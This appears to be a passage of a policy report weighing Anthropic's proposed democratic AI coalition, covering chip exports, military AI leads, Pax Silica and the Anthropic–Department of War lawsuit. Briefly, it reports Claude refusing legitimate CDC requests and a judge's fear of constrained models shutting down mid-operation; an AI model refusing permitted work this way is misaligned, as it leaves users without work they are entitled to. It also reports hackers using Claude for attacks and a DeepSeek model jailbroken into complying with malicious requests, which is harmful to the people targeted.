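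China still depends on Western AI hardware. DeepSeek's next model fell behind schedule because the company tried to train it on Huawei chips, and DeepSeek was still running most of its services on Western hardware. But export controls were in force at the time, so China can remain dependent without large legal sales. Such sales would not necessarily increase its dependence either. The Chinese government banned the H20 to prevent that, and an executive at a large Chinese cloud company dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the country's efforts to make its own.

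Huawei will probably sell every chip it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market, because a shortage of memory keeps it from making enough. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) points out that even Huawei's flagship 910C chip relied on parts from Taiwan and South Korea, including nearly three million that TSMC had made for a Huawei shell company. When memory is scarce, selling a chip to China may also leave one fewer for American companies to buy.

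The H200's age matters less than how it compares with the chips China could use instead. FDD (2026), a think tank that opposes selling the H200 to China, says it is six times as powerful as the other American chips China is allowed to buy. A buyer who can't get the newest chips can also connect more of the older ones, which takes more electricity, but China has plenty of it.

Rare earths are the best remaining argument for selling chips to China. American companies need Chinese magnets for drones, missiles and aircraft, so if China retaliated against a chip ban by withholding them, the ban could leave the United States with fewer weapons as well as less revenue. If Lutnick was right, a limited sale might be worth it. But if the United States gave up chips whenever China withheld magnets, China would learn to do it again, and the coalition's chip policy would last only until the next trade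 dispute.

### From better models to better weapons

Amodei's comparison of US Marines with medieval swordsmen holds only if a three-year lead in AI can produce a gap in weapons of about 500 years. His own forecasts don't support a gap that large. In 2024 he expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, which is about ten times the normal speed. If AI did the same for weapons, a country that got it three years before its rivals would gain about 30 years of research, the gap Aschenbrenner saw in the Gulf War. That lead would be enormous, but a 500-year gap would require research to move at more than 150 times the normal speed.

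| Lead in powerful AI | Weapons research gained at ten times the normal speed |
|---|---|
| 7 months (the average gap in models since 2023) | About 6 years |
| 12 to 24 months (Anthropic's aim) | 10 to 20 years |
| 36 months (Amodei's comparison) | 30 years |

But research alone doesn't win wars. Bauschard points out that someone still has to find the minerals for a drone, make the parts, power the factory, train the crew and get the drone to the battlefield. The United States chose the F-35 fighter's design in 2001, but the first squadron wasn't ready for combat until 2015. In 1940 France had tanks as good as Germany's, and often better armoured, but lost in six weeks to an army that had worked out how to use its tanks together.

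Anthropic says that when a new model brings a new ability in targeting, hacking or coordinating swarms, the government that controls the model can field that ability "in weeks, not years". China's armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles. Weeks may be realistic for software that runs on equipment an army already owns, but much less so for a new kind of drone, which has to be built in large numbers.

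The American lead in fielded AI weapons equals its lead in models, plus the time China needs to turn a model into a weapon, minus the time America needs. The fielding times below are invented.

| Weapon | American lead in models | American time to field it | Chinese time to field it | American lead in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tool | 7 months | 1 month | 1 month | 7 months |
| New drone | 7 months | 24 months | 12 months | China is 5 months ahead |
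| New drone | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | None |
| New drone | 24 months | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months |

If China can build things twice as fast, America needs AI models more than a year ahead of China's to field new drones first, and China could still build more of them afterwards. AI might shorten the American delay by designing better factories, as Chhabra hopes, but those factories would also take time to build.

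In September 2026 Amodei warned that China could use a lead in AI to dominate democracies with AI-driven drones. He may be right, because China has the factories to make them. An equally long American lead would give the United States less of an advantage, because it has less capacity to manufacture drones. China's manufacturing capacity is therefore a stronger reason for democracies to avoid falling behind in AI than to expect military superiority from a lead.

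### Evidence from Ukraine and from cyber operations

The war in Ukraine has been the largest test so far of AI in weapons, and production and quick adaptation have counted for far more in it than having the best model. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has a frontier model, yet Arbel and Tokson note that both sides use some drones that can identify and destroy a target without a person's explicit permission. The software that guides a drone to a tank has to run on a small chip on board, often without a connection, so a model that needs a data centre is of little use there. Ukraine built more than two million drones in 2024, many with Chinese parts, and both armies have constantly changed their designs to get around jamming.

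The war is weaker evidence about tasks that do suit a frontier model, such as planning a campaign or searching intercepted messages, and neither side has had anything like powerful AI. But it does show that an army can get a lot out of AI that is years behind the frontier, which limits what China would lose by being a few months behind.

A better model is most likely to bring a quick military advantage in cyber operations, because the model can do much of the work itself and nobody has to build anything. The joint British and American tests suggest that even a few months can separate a model that can take full control of a browser from one that can't. A country with a lead can also use that lead for defense, by fixing its own software first.

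Rivals may also benefit from the lead, though. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. The hackers could use Claude, so they didn't need an equally good Chinese model. Anthropic noticed and closed the accounts, which it could not have done with an open-weight model.

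Successful hacking has also won fewer battles than many people expected. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's forces relied on. The Ukrainians found other ways to communicate and held Kyiv. A far more capable AI could attack many more systems at once, and keep attacking as defenders repaired them. But it still couldn't reach computers that were never connected to a network, which Arbel and Tokson say include many of China's nuclear systems.

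### How long a lead would have to be

Arbel and Tokson argue that a military lead in AI is temporary because weapons spread. In their view, a country could win permanently only by using its lead to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research or threaten it into submission. They accept that an American lead is useful, but think it is no different in kind from a lead in any other industry.

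The best answer to them is Amodei's argument that a leader whose AI helps build better AI could keep pulling away. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. Even if they are wrong, a rival seven months behind could start the same process seven months later and reach each level in turn. The leader would be safe from the rival only if it stopped the rival from following, by attacking it, cutting off its chips or preventing it from copying the leader's AI.

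| What the lead is supposed to do | What it would take | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Let defenders fix software before rivals have an equally good model | A few months in models, if people install the fixes quickly | America has the lead, but fixing is slow |
| Provide better hacking tools | A few months in models, renewed with each generation | America was well ahead in the summer's tests |
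| Help to defend Taiwan | Better weapons in service, and enough of them to last through a war | No public measure; China has more factories |
| Repeat the Gulf War against a conventional army | Two to three years in powerful AI at ten times the normal research speed, plus time to build | Far from it |
| Put Marines against swordsmen | Three years, with research more than 150 times faster | No evidence for it |
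| Disarm a nuclear power | Near-certainty of finding and stopping every weapon, however long the lead | No evidence for it |
| Stay ahead permanently | Self-improving AI and a way to stop rivals from following | Rivals are still following |

The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic aims for would be enough for the cyber claims to hold, and it could give American forces an advantage in a conventional war if industry could turn designs into weapons in time. It falls short of the "robust military superiority" that Amodei wanted in 2024, at least against China. A coalition with that lead could still offer its partners better drones and better protection from hackers, which may matter more to them than the promise of military dominance in the distant future.

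## Whether shared benefits would bring other countries into the coalition

Few countries will ever build a frontier model, so the coalition could offer most countries something they can't make themselves. Amodei wants to make membership as attractive as possible and to make clear what countries would lose by staying outside. New members will join only if China can't give them something nearly as good. The coalition will have power over them after they join only if it can withdraw the benefits.

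### What the coalition could give, and take back

| Benefit | What happens if the coalition withdraws it |
|---|---|
| Access to a frontier model over the internet | It stops within minutes |
| An American-run data centre in the country | The operator can shut it down, but the government could seize the building and the chips |
| Chips the country owns | They keep working, but the country can't replace them and they fall behind within a few years |
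| Protection from cyberattacks | Monitoring stops, but software that someone has already fixed stays fixed |
| A share of AI companies' revenue | Future payments stop |
| New medicines | Shipments stop, unless the country can make the drugs itself |
| Open-weight models and trained engineers | The country keeps them |

In return, Amodei would ask members to keep chips from adversaries, adopt compatible safety rules and reject AI-powered repression. In actual deals, Washington has also wanted its partners to remove Chinese equipment and invest in the United States.

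Cutting off a service can work quickly. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine to push it towards peace talks with Russia. About a week later Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal, and the United States resumed sharing. But every other government that relies on American intelligence could see that Washington had cut off a democracy that was being invaded. A country whose hospitals and tax office ran on an American AI model would have even more to lose, and so more reason to keep an alternative ready.

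Benefits that the coalition can't take back don't create this fear, but they also don't give the coalition lasting influence. They are better suited to rewarding something a country does once, such as removing its Huawei equipment. A promise never to use AI for repression has to hold for decades, so the coalition would need to offer something in return that it could stop supplying.

### How Atoms for Peace worked

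Atoms for Peace, the precedent Amodei names, began with President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. Nephew and Bowen (2025), in *Updating the ‘Atoms for Peace’ bargain for the new nuclear age*, recall his fear that nuclear-armed countries would keep watching each other with hostility forever. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity.

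The uranium bank never became important. Instead, Congress changed the law in 1954 so that the United States could share nuclear technology, and the government signed agreements with dozens of countries. It supplied small research reactors and fuel and trained foreign scientists, and the recipients promised not to use any of this for weapons. The Soviet Union soon made similar offers to friendly countries.

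The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear power and check that countries did not divert it to weapons. At first it could inspect only the plants and material that a particular agreement covered, so a country could legally build a bomb with anything else it had.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, closed this gap for its members. Those without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. In exchange, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

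### Whether civilian help spread nuclear weapons

In the 1950s Canada agreed to build India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. In May 1974 India used plutonium from the reactor to set off a nuclear explosion, which it called peaceful.

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter terms of sale. But the reactor ran until 2010, 36 years after the test. In 2008 the United States persuaded the other suppliers to exempt India from their rules, largely because it wanted a strong India to balance China. A member of Amodei's coalition might reasonably conclude that it would be forgiven for breaking its promises if it became useful enough.

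*Spreading Temptation* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, makes the best-known case that India was part of a pattern. It examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received more civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. The help gave them trained people and equipment, which made a bomb look cheaper and easier to build.

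Other researchers have disputed this. Matthew Kroenig argues in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) that the dangerous exports are sensitive ones, such as bomb designs and plants for making weapons-grade material, and that ordinary civilian assistance matters much less. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) took an intermediate position, finding that IAEA assistance was linked to weapons programmes when it concerned the production and processing of nuclear fuel.

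Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Such programmes give a country technical skills, but they also make a secret weapons effort easier to notice and give the country more to lose from sanctions.

These findings are hard to reconcile completely, partly because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help, and partly because Fuhrmann counted agreements while Miller looked at power programmes. Miller's explanation fits the case of South Korea, which planned in the mid-1970s to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. Seoul cancelled the purchase in 1976 after the United States threatened to block a loan for a South Korean power station and to reconsider the alliance.

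Washington's threat worked on South Korea because it involved a benefit it could still withhold, but South Korea also had American troops defending it from the North. The same threat would have meant much less to a country that did not already depend on the United States.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, so treaties, alliances, threats and inspections have together limited the spread of nuclear weapons far better than he expected, but nobody knows how much sharing reactors contributed.

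### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like nuclear reactors, AI has peaceful uses that countries badly want and military uses that frighten their neighbours. A few countries control the supply of chips, as a few once controlled the supply of reactors and fuel, so they can attach conditions. In one way, chips are a better source of influence because they become outdated quickly. India could keep using its Canadian reactor for decades, but a country cut off from new chips would be far behind within five years.

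Checking that a country has kept its promise would be much harder for AI than for nuclear material. IAEA inspectors can weigh a country's uranium to find out whether any is missing. Inspectors at a data centre can count the chips, but a country can use the same chips to search for new antibiotics or to read its citizens' messages. To find out which, the coalition would have to monitor what the chips were doing, and many governments would regard that as spying.

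The two bargains also differ in what countries must give up. A country that gave up nuclear weapons could hope that its neighbours would do the same, which would make it safer, but a ruler who gives up AI surveillance gets no such benefit when a neighbouring ruler gives it up too.

Perhaps the most important difference is that Washington and Moscow both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and the Soviet Union usually made its customers return their used fuel, so a country that disliked the American conditions had trouble finding an easier supplier. With AI, governments that dislike the coalition's conditions can turn to China, which doesn't ask its customers to limit surveillance.

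### The 2025 chip tiers

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that sorted the world's chip buyers into three groups.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
| Second | Most other countries, including Poland, Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | A basic limit of about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, and more for buyers and governments that met security conditions |
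| Third | About two dozen countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia | Practically none |

All the countries in the first group were democracies, but the rule left many democracies out. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first group. Poland, which spends a larger share of its income on defence than almost any other NATO country, was in the same group as the Gulf monarchies.

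The second group's terms were the closest any government has come to offering a conditional carrot worldwide. A country could roughly double its limit by reaching an agreement with the United States on export controls and security. Anthropic supported the rule and suggested ways to strengthen it, but Nvidia and many affected governments opposed it.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The reversal showed other governments that an American offer could change completely within four months. Because the rule never took full effect, nobody knows how many of them would have accepted its conditions.

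### Exports and the Gulf data centres

The new administration preferred to sell American AI to other countries. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The government supports the packages it selects with loans and diplomatic help.

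Amodei has mixed feelings about this approach. In June 2026 he criticised the instinct to treat AI as trade policy aimed at spreading American technology around the world. A month earlier, Anthropic had urged the administration to promote exports. The two positions are compatible if sales come with the conditions Amodei wants. But the order that created the export program requires exporters to follow American security and export rules, and does not address how the buyer's police may use AI.

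The largest deals so far have been with Gulf monarchies. When Trump visited in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The basic limit in the Biden rule was 50,000 over three years, though American cloud companies could have applied to install more there.

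The United States approved the chip exports some time after announcing them. In November 2025 it allowed G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The UAE has also promised to invest heavily in the United States, and G42 had earlier agreed to remove Chinese equipment so that it could work with Microsoft.

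These deals show that offering benefits can change whom a country works with. G42 had close ties to Chinese companies and gave up many of those ties to get American technology. The UAE doesn't hold competitive national elections, and G42's chairman is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The United States wanted electricity, money and for the UAE to distance itself from China, and it got all three without asking for political reform.

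Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in September 2025, four months before Amodei warned that non-democratic countries might seize large data centres within their borders.

### Pax Silica

The nearest thing to a coalition in late 2026 is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. It covers areas from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. Seven countries signed its non-binding declaration at the start. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists 24 countries and the European Union as signatories by August 2026.

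The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents Pax Silica as a source of both economic security and new opportunities for European business. The business benefits are becoming more specific. According to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026), members that ship valuable AI products through Panama will get a service called Pax Pass. A shipping benefit like this is easy to withdraw, and withdrawing it would hurt nobody's health, so it is a much more usable carrot than a vaccine.

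Some members went further in November 2026, when the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to protect sensitive technology and the ports, power supplies and communications that AI depends on. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they will set up five working groups and coordinate against economic coercion. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign soon afterwards.

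Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, gave a practical reason for cooperating. He said the engineers who can design a chip, the equipment for making it and the port it leaves from may each be in a different country, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is politicising the supply chain.

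Pax Silica carries out much of Amodei's first principle, managing the supply chain together, but it doesn't include his ban on AI-powered repression, and it leans away from his position on safety. In June 2026, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate statement on AI that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The number of signatures therefore shows that countries will accept an easy offer from Washington, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept Amodei's.

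### Democracy or usefulness?

The table sorts the 24 countries by the rating that Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, gave them in 2025. Some lists also include Paraguay and Portugal.

| Rating | Pax Silica members |
|---|---|
| Free (17) | Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Greece, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Panama, South Korea, Sweden, the United States |
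| Partly free (4) | El Salvador, India, the Philippines, Singapore |
| Not free (3) | Kazakhstan, Qatar, the UAE |

About 71% of the members are free, compared with 44% of all countries. But Washington may not have chosen them for being democracies, because rich democracies also make most of the world's chips and chipmaking machines.

Usefulness explains why some countries that aren't free are members. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need, and Kazakhstan mines more uranium than any other country. Both Qatar and the UAE have cheap energy and a lot of money. Usefulness also explains why several of the democracies are members. Chile has copper and lithium, Panama has its canal, and The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) predicts that Norway will help develop new sources of critical minerals. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*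 stresses the Netherlands' control of the machines that make advanced chips, and argues that Europe weakens its own bargaining position by lacking a common chip policy.

Usefulness doesn't fully explain who has joined, though. Taiwan is a democracy that makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it isn't a formal signatory. It supported the principles in a separate joint statement, according to Startmag, probably because so few governments recognise it as a state. Malaysia, which tests and packages a large share of the world's chips, isn't a signatory either. When Pax Silica began, Fortune (2025) noted that Singapore was the only member from South-East Asia, although America had closer trade ties with Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. El Salvador has no obvious place in the AI supply chain, but its president is a friend of Trump's.

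The US government seems to want countries that are useful and friendly, and to regard democracy as a bonus. Nuclear suppliers seem to have chosen partners in a similar way. In another 2009 study, Fuhrmann found that they mostly helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies, although democratic suppliers also favoured other democracies.

Admitting countries for what they can supply is a sensible way to secure a supply chain, but it makes the strategy's political aim harder to reach, because a ruler who can join by supplying helium doesn't need to release political prisoners. If the coalition later added Amodei's conditions, it might have to expel a member that its companies relied on for helium or electricity.

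### What membership costs the Philippines

The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* describes plans for its first infrastructure project, an industrial zone of about 16 square kilometres at New Clark City. The United States would get a supplier of minerals and electronics outside China, and the Philippines could get factories and better-paid work.

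Many Filipinos don't think this is a good deal. More than 70 organisations have joined a network against Pax Silica, and tens of thousands of people protested in November. Maxwell reports a government estimate that the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, enough for 600,000 people at 150 litres each. Farmers and activists also fear that the hub will displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

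Sovereignty became another source of anger in May. The head of the Philippine agency in charge of the site said the country had refused a US request for the zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was to give investors legal certainty.

Amodei promises members full authority over their own affairs, but local people may judge the coalition by a dispute like this one. People living near the hub could lose their land and water before the country as a whole sees the benefits he describes, such as cheaper medicines and faster growth. A future Philippine government could win votes by pulling out of the coalition.

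### China's counter-offer

China's main offer is cheap AI that anyone can keep. A country that downloads an open-weight model from DeepSeek or Alibaba can run it without permission, and China can't switch it off. Huawei and Alibaba also sell cloud services abroad, and developing countries can join a new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up about 17% of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, and American models about 16%. Downloads are a poor measure of how much people use a model, because one company can download a copy and serve millions of customers with it.

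In a January 2026 report on the spread of AI, Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of use by country. It was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It was far lower in most of the West, and between 11% and 14% in several African countries, including Ethiopia and Uganda. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, and the figures predate the latest Chinese models, but they suggest that China has done best where American services are blocked or expensive.

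In May 2026 Anthropic said that businesses still used Chinese open-weight models less than the best American ones. China is short of chips, so Huawei has few to spare for data centres abroad. Chinese models are easier to misuse. American government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

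For many buyers, the two offers are compatible, because a country can run a free Chinese model on American chips. Singapore, a founding member of the US-led Pax Silica, did something close to this in November 2025. Its national AI programme, which had previously used models from Meta and Google, built a new model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen.

### Why many countries would rather not choose

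Around 70% of the world's economies trade more with China than with the United States, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Many of them also rely on America for security, investment or technology. Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute surveys South-East Asian officials, academics and business people every year. If forced to choose between the two powers, 50.5% of respondents would have sided with China in 2024 and 47.7% in 2025. A government that picked either side would therefore anger about half of its own elite.

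Malaysia faced American pressure over AI chips in May 2025. A deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. That month the US Commerce Department had warned that using Huawei's AI chips could break American export rules.

An example with invented numbers shows the tradeoff in keeping both suppliers. Suppose the coalition's AI is worth 10 a year to a country and China's is worth 6. If the country relies only on the coalition, it gets 10 normally but 2 if it loses access. Keeping both costs an extra 1 a year, so it gets 9 normally and 5 if the coalition cuts it off, because it can still use China's open-weight models.

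| Yearly chance that the coalition cuts the country off | Coalition only | Both | China only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **9.2** | 8.6 | 6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | **7.4** | 6 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.8 | **6** |

The country should keep both if it thinks the chance of being cut off is between 25% and 75%. Better coalition AI would make membership more valuable, but the country would still have reason to keep a backup. The coalition could do more to win such a country over by making its supply dependable, for example with long contracts that a new American president could not easily cancel. But the coalition would then have less power to punish members that broke the rules.

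The coalition could also forbid its members to use Chinese AI. In the example, a country that saw a 40% chance of being cut off by the coalition would still join, because the expected value of joining would be 6.8, compared with 6 for Chinese AI. If it thought the chance was above 50%, it would choose China. If Chinese models improved until they were worth 8, it would choose China at any chance above 25%.

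Pax Silica has avoided this problem so far by not making countries choose between the American group and the Chinese one. Kazakhstan and Singapore belong to both. This has helped Pax Silica grow quickly, but Amodei's 2024 plan also relied on isolating the coalition's worst adversaries, and members don't isolate China if they keep buying from it and working with it.

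## Whether democracies would misuse the same power

The frontier models, drones and shared intelligence that would attract countries to the coalition would also help member governments control their own people. Critics object that the strategy would give a few governments and companies the tools its supporters fear in authoritarian hands, and that some of those governments may not stay democratic. Amodei shares a similar worry and writes that it may soon be unsafe to entrust AI fully to either governments or companies. He still wants democracies to have it first, so his plan depends on whether they can restrain themselves in time.

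### When soldiers refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out. The soldiers mostly held back, and within three hours 190 lawmakers had gathered and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it credited the lawmakers' success partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. South Korea makes much of the memory used in AI chips, so it would be one of the coalition's most important members.

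A swarm of armed drones would not hold back, as human soldiers might, unless somebody had designed it to. Amodei fears that AI would remove this human check in democracies as well as in dictatorships. He also fears that a government could use AI to entrench itself quickly or in secret, before a court or parliament found out.

People in democracies don't always refuse such orders. In 1942 the US government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, and soldiers and officials carried out the orders. Human reluctance is an unreliable safeguard, but in Seoul it gave the legislature the few hours it needed.

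Autonomous weapons could in principle be more reliable than soldiers at refusing illegal orders. Amodei suggests training them to look for legitimate oversight and respond to it, so that every drone in an army would refuse. But whoever controlled the training could remove that refusal from every drone at once. A president with an automated army might then need the cooperation of only a few engineers, rather than the hundreds of soldiers Yoon needed.

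### Which of Amodei's safeguards already exist

Amodei proposes four safeguards for the United States and wants coalition members to adopt similar ones. No member seems to have all four in law, and the closest existing rules have large gaps.

| Safeguard | Closest existing rule | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons answer to courts, legislatures and senior commanders | A Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | It is a department policy, which the department can change, and it gives courts no off switch |
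| No fully autonomous weapons against a country's own people | The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 limits the use of American troops in law enforcement | It has exceptions, such as the Insurrection Act, and does not cover the police |
| No bulk purchases of personal data to get round privacy law | Montana restricted such purchases by its own agencies in 2025, and European data protection law limits what police may collect | American federal agencies can still buy data, and EU law leaves national security to each member state |
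| AI advice as good as the government's for anyone facing government action | Many democracies give criminal defendants a right to a lawyer | It does not cover AI, and often does not cover civil cases |

The third safeguard has come closest to becoming American federal law. In January 2024 the National Security Agency acknowledged that it bought records of Americans' internet use without a warrant. That April the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never passed the bill.

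The European Union has gone furthest in restricting surveillance in general. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as preventing a terrorist attack. But the act exempts AI that governments use only for defence or national security, which includes most of the uses Amodei worries about.

A right to equal AI advice would be hard to implement. Governments sometimes get powerful models before the public does, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview. A small business disputing a tax bill could get equally good advice only if the tax office gave up its better model or the business got access to it too. Amodei suggests basing the right on existing guarantees of fair procedure, but does not say who would pay for it.

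### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In the autumn of 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on how it used Claude. Intelligence and defence agencies had been using the model since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

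The department wanted the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the undisputed facts set out in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws without AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

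Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Amodei refused two days later.

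| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws |
| 4 March | Under Secretary Emil Michael emails Amodei that they are "very close" to agreeing on a contract |
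| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| Later in March | Lin temporarily blocks the measures challenged in San Francisco |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation challenged there |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its main claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
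| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

#### The government's case

Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, argues that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business. But it says a company should not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

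Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. His example was an officer under attack by a swarm of drones, who could not wait for that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object to it.

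AI models sometimes refuse legitimate work. In 2025 Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic fixed the problem, but a similar refusal in combat could lead to deaths. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in Washington, described the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

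The United States was also at war at the time. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that humans made the final decisions. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

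#### The company's case

The government's written justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Lin found no evidence for this. Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once it is on the department's systems, and cannot see what the department asks it. Government lawyers largely dropped the argument and said instead that they could no longer trust the company, partly because of how it had behaved in the press.

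Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its opinions, and had not given it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She noted that Michael was still negotiating a contract two days after calling the company an "unacceptable" threat. But she agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

A company's refusal to sell a product for some purpose doesn't stop the army from buying a different one, and this is the best answer to the complaint about a private veto. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it. The argument would be weaker if Claude were the only model good enough for an important task, which could happen if one company pulled far ahead.

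#### Why the courts disagreed

The two courts applied different laws. The law before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its use. The majority in Washington read "manipulate" as to operate or control something, with no bad motive needed, and said the law was about "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

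Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover hostile people who use deception. CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the government could now treat ordinary licence terms as a security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks the majority relied too much on a dictionary and too little on what Congress said the law was for. Henderson's reading seems more natural, because a saboteur hides what they are doing, whereas Anthropic put its limits in a contract the department could decline to sign.

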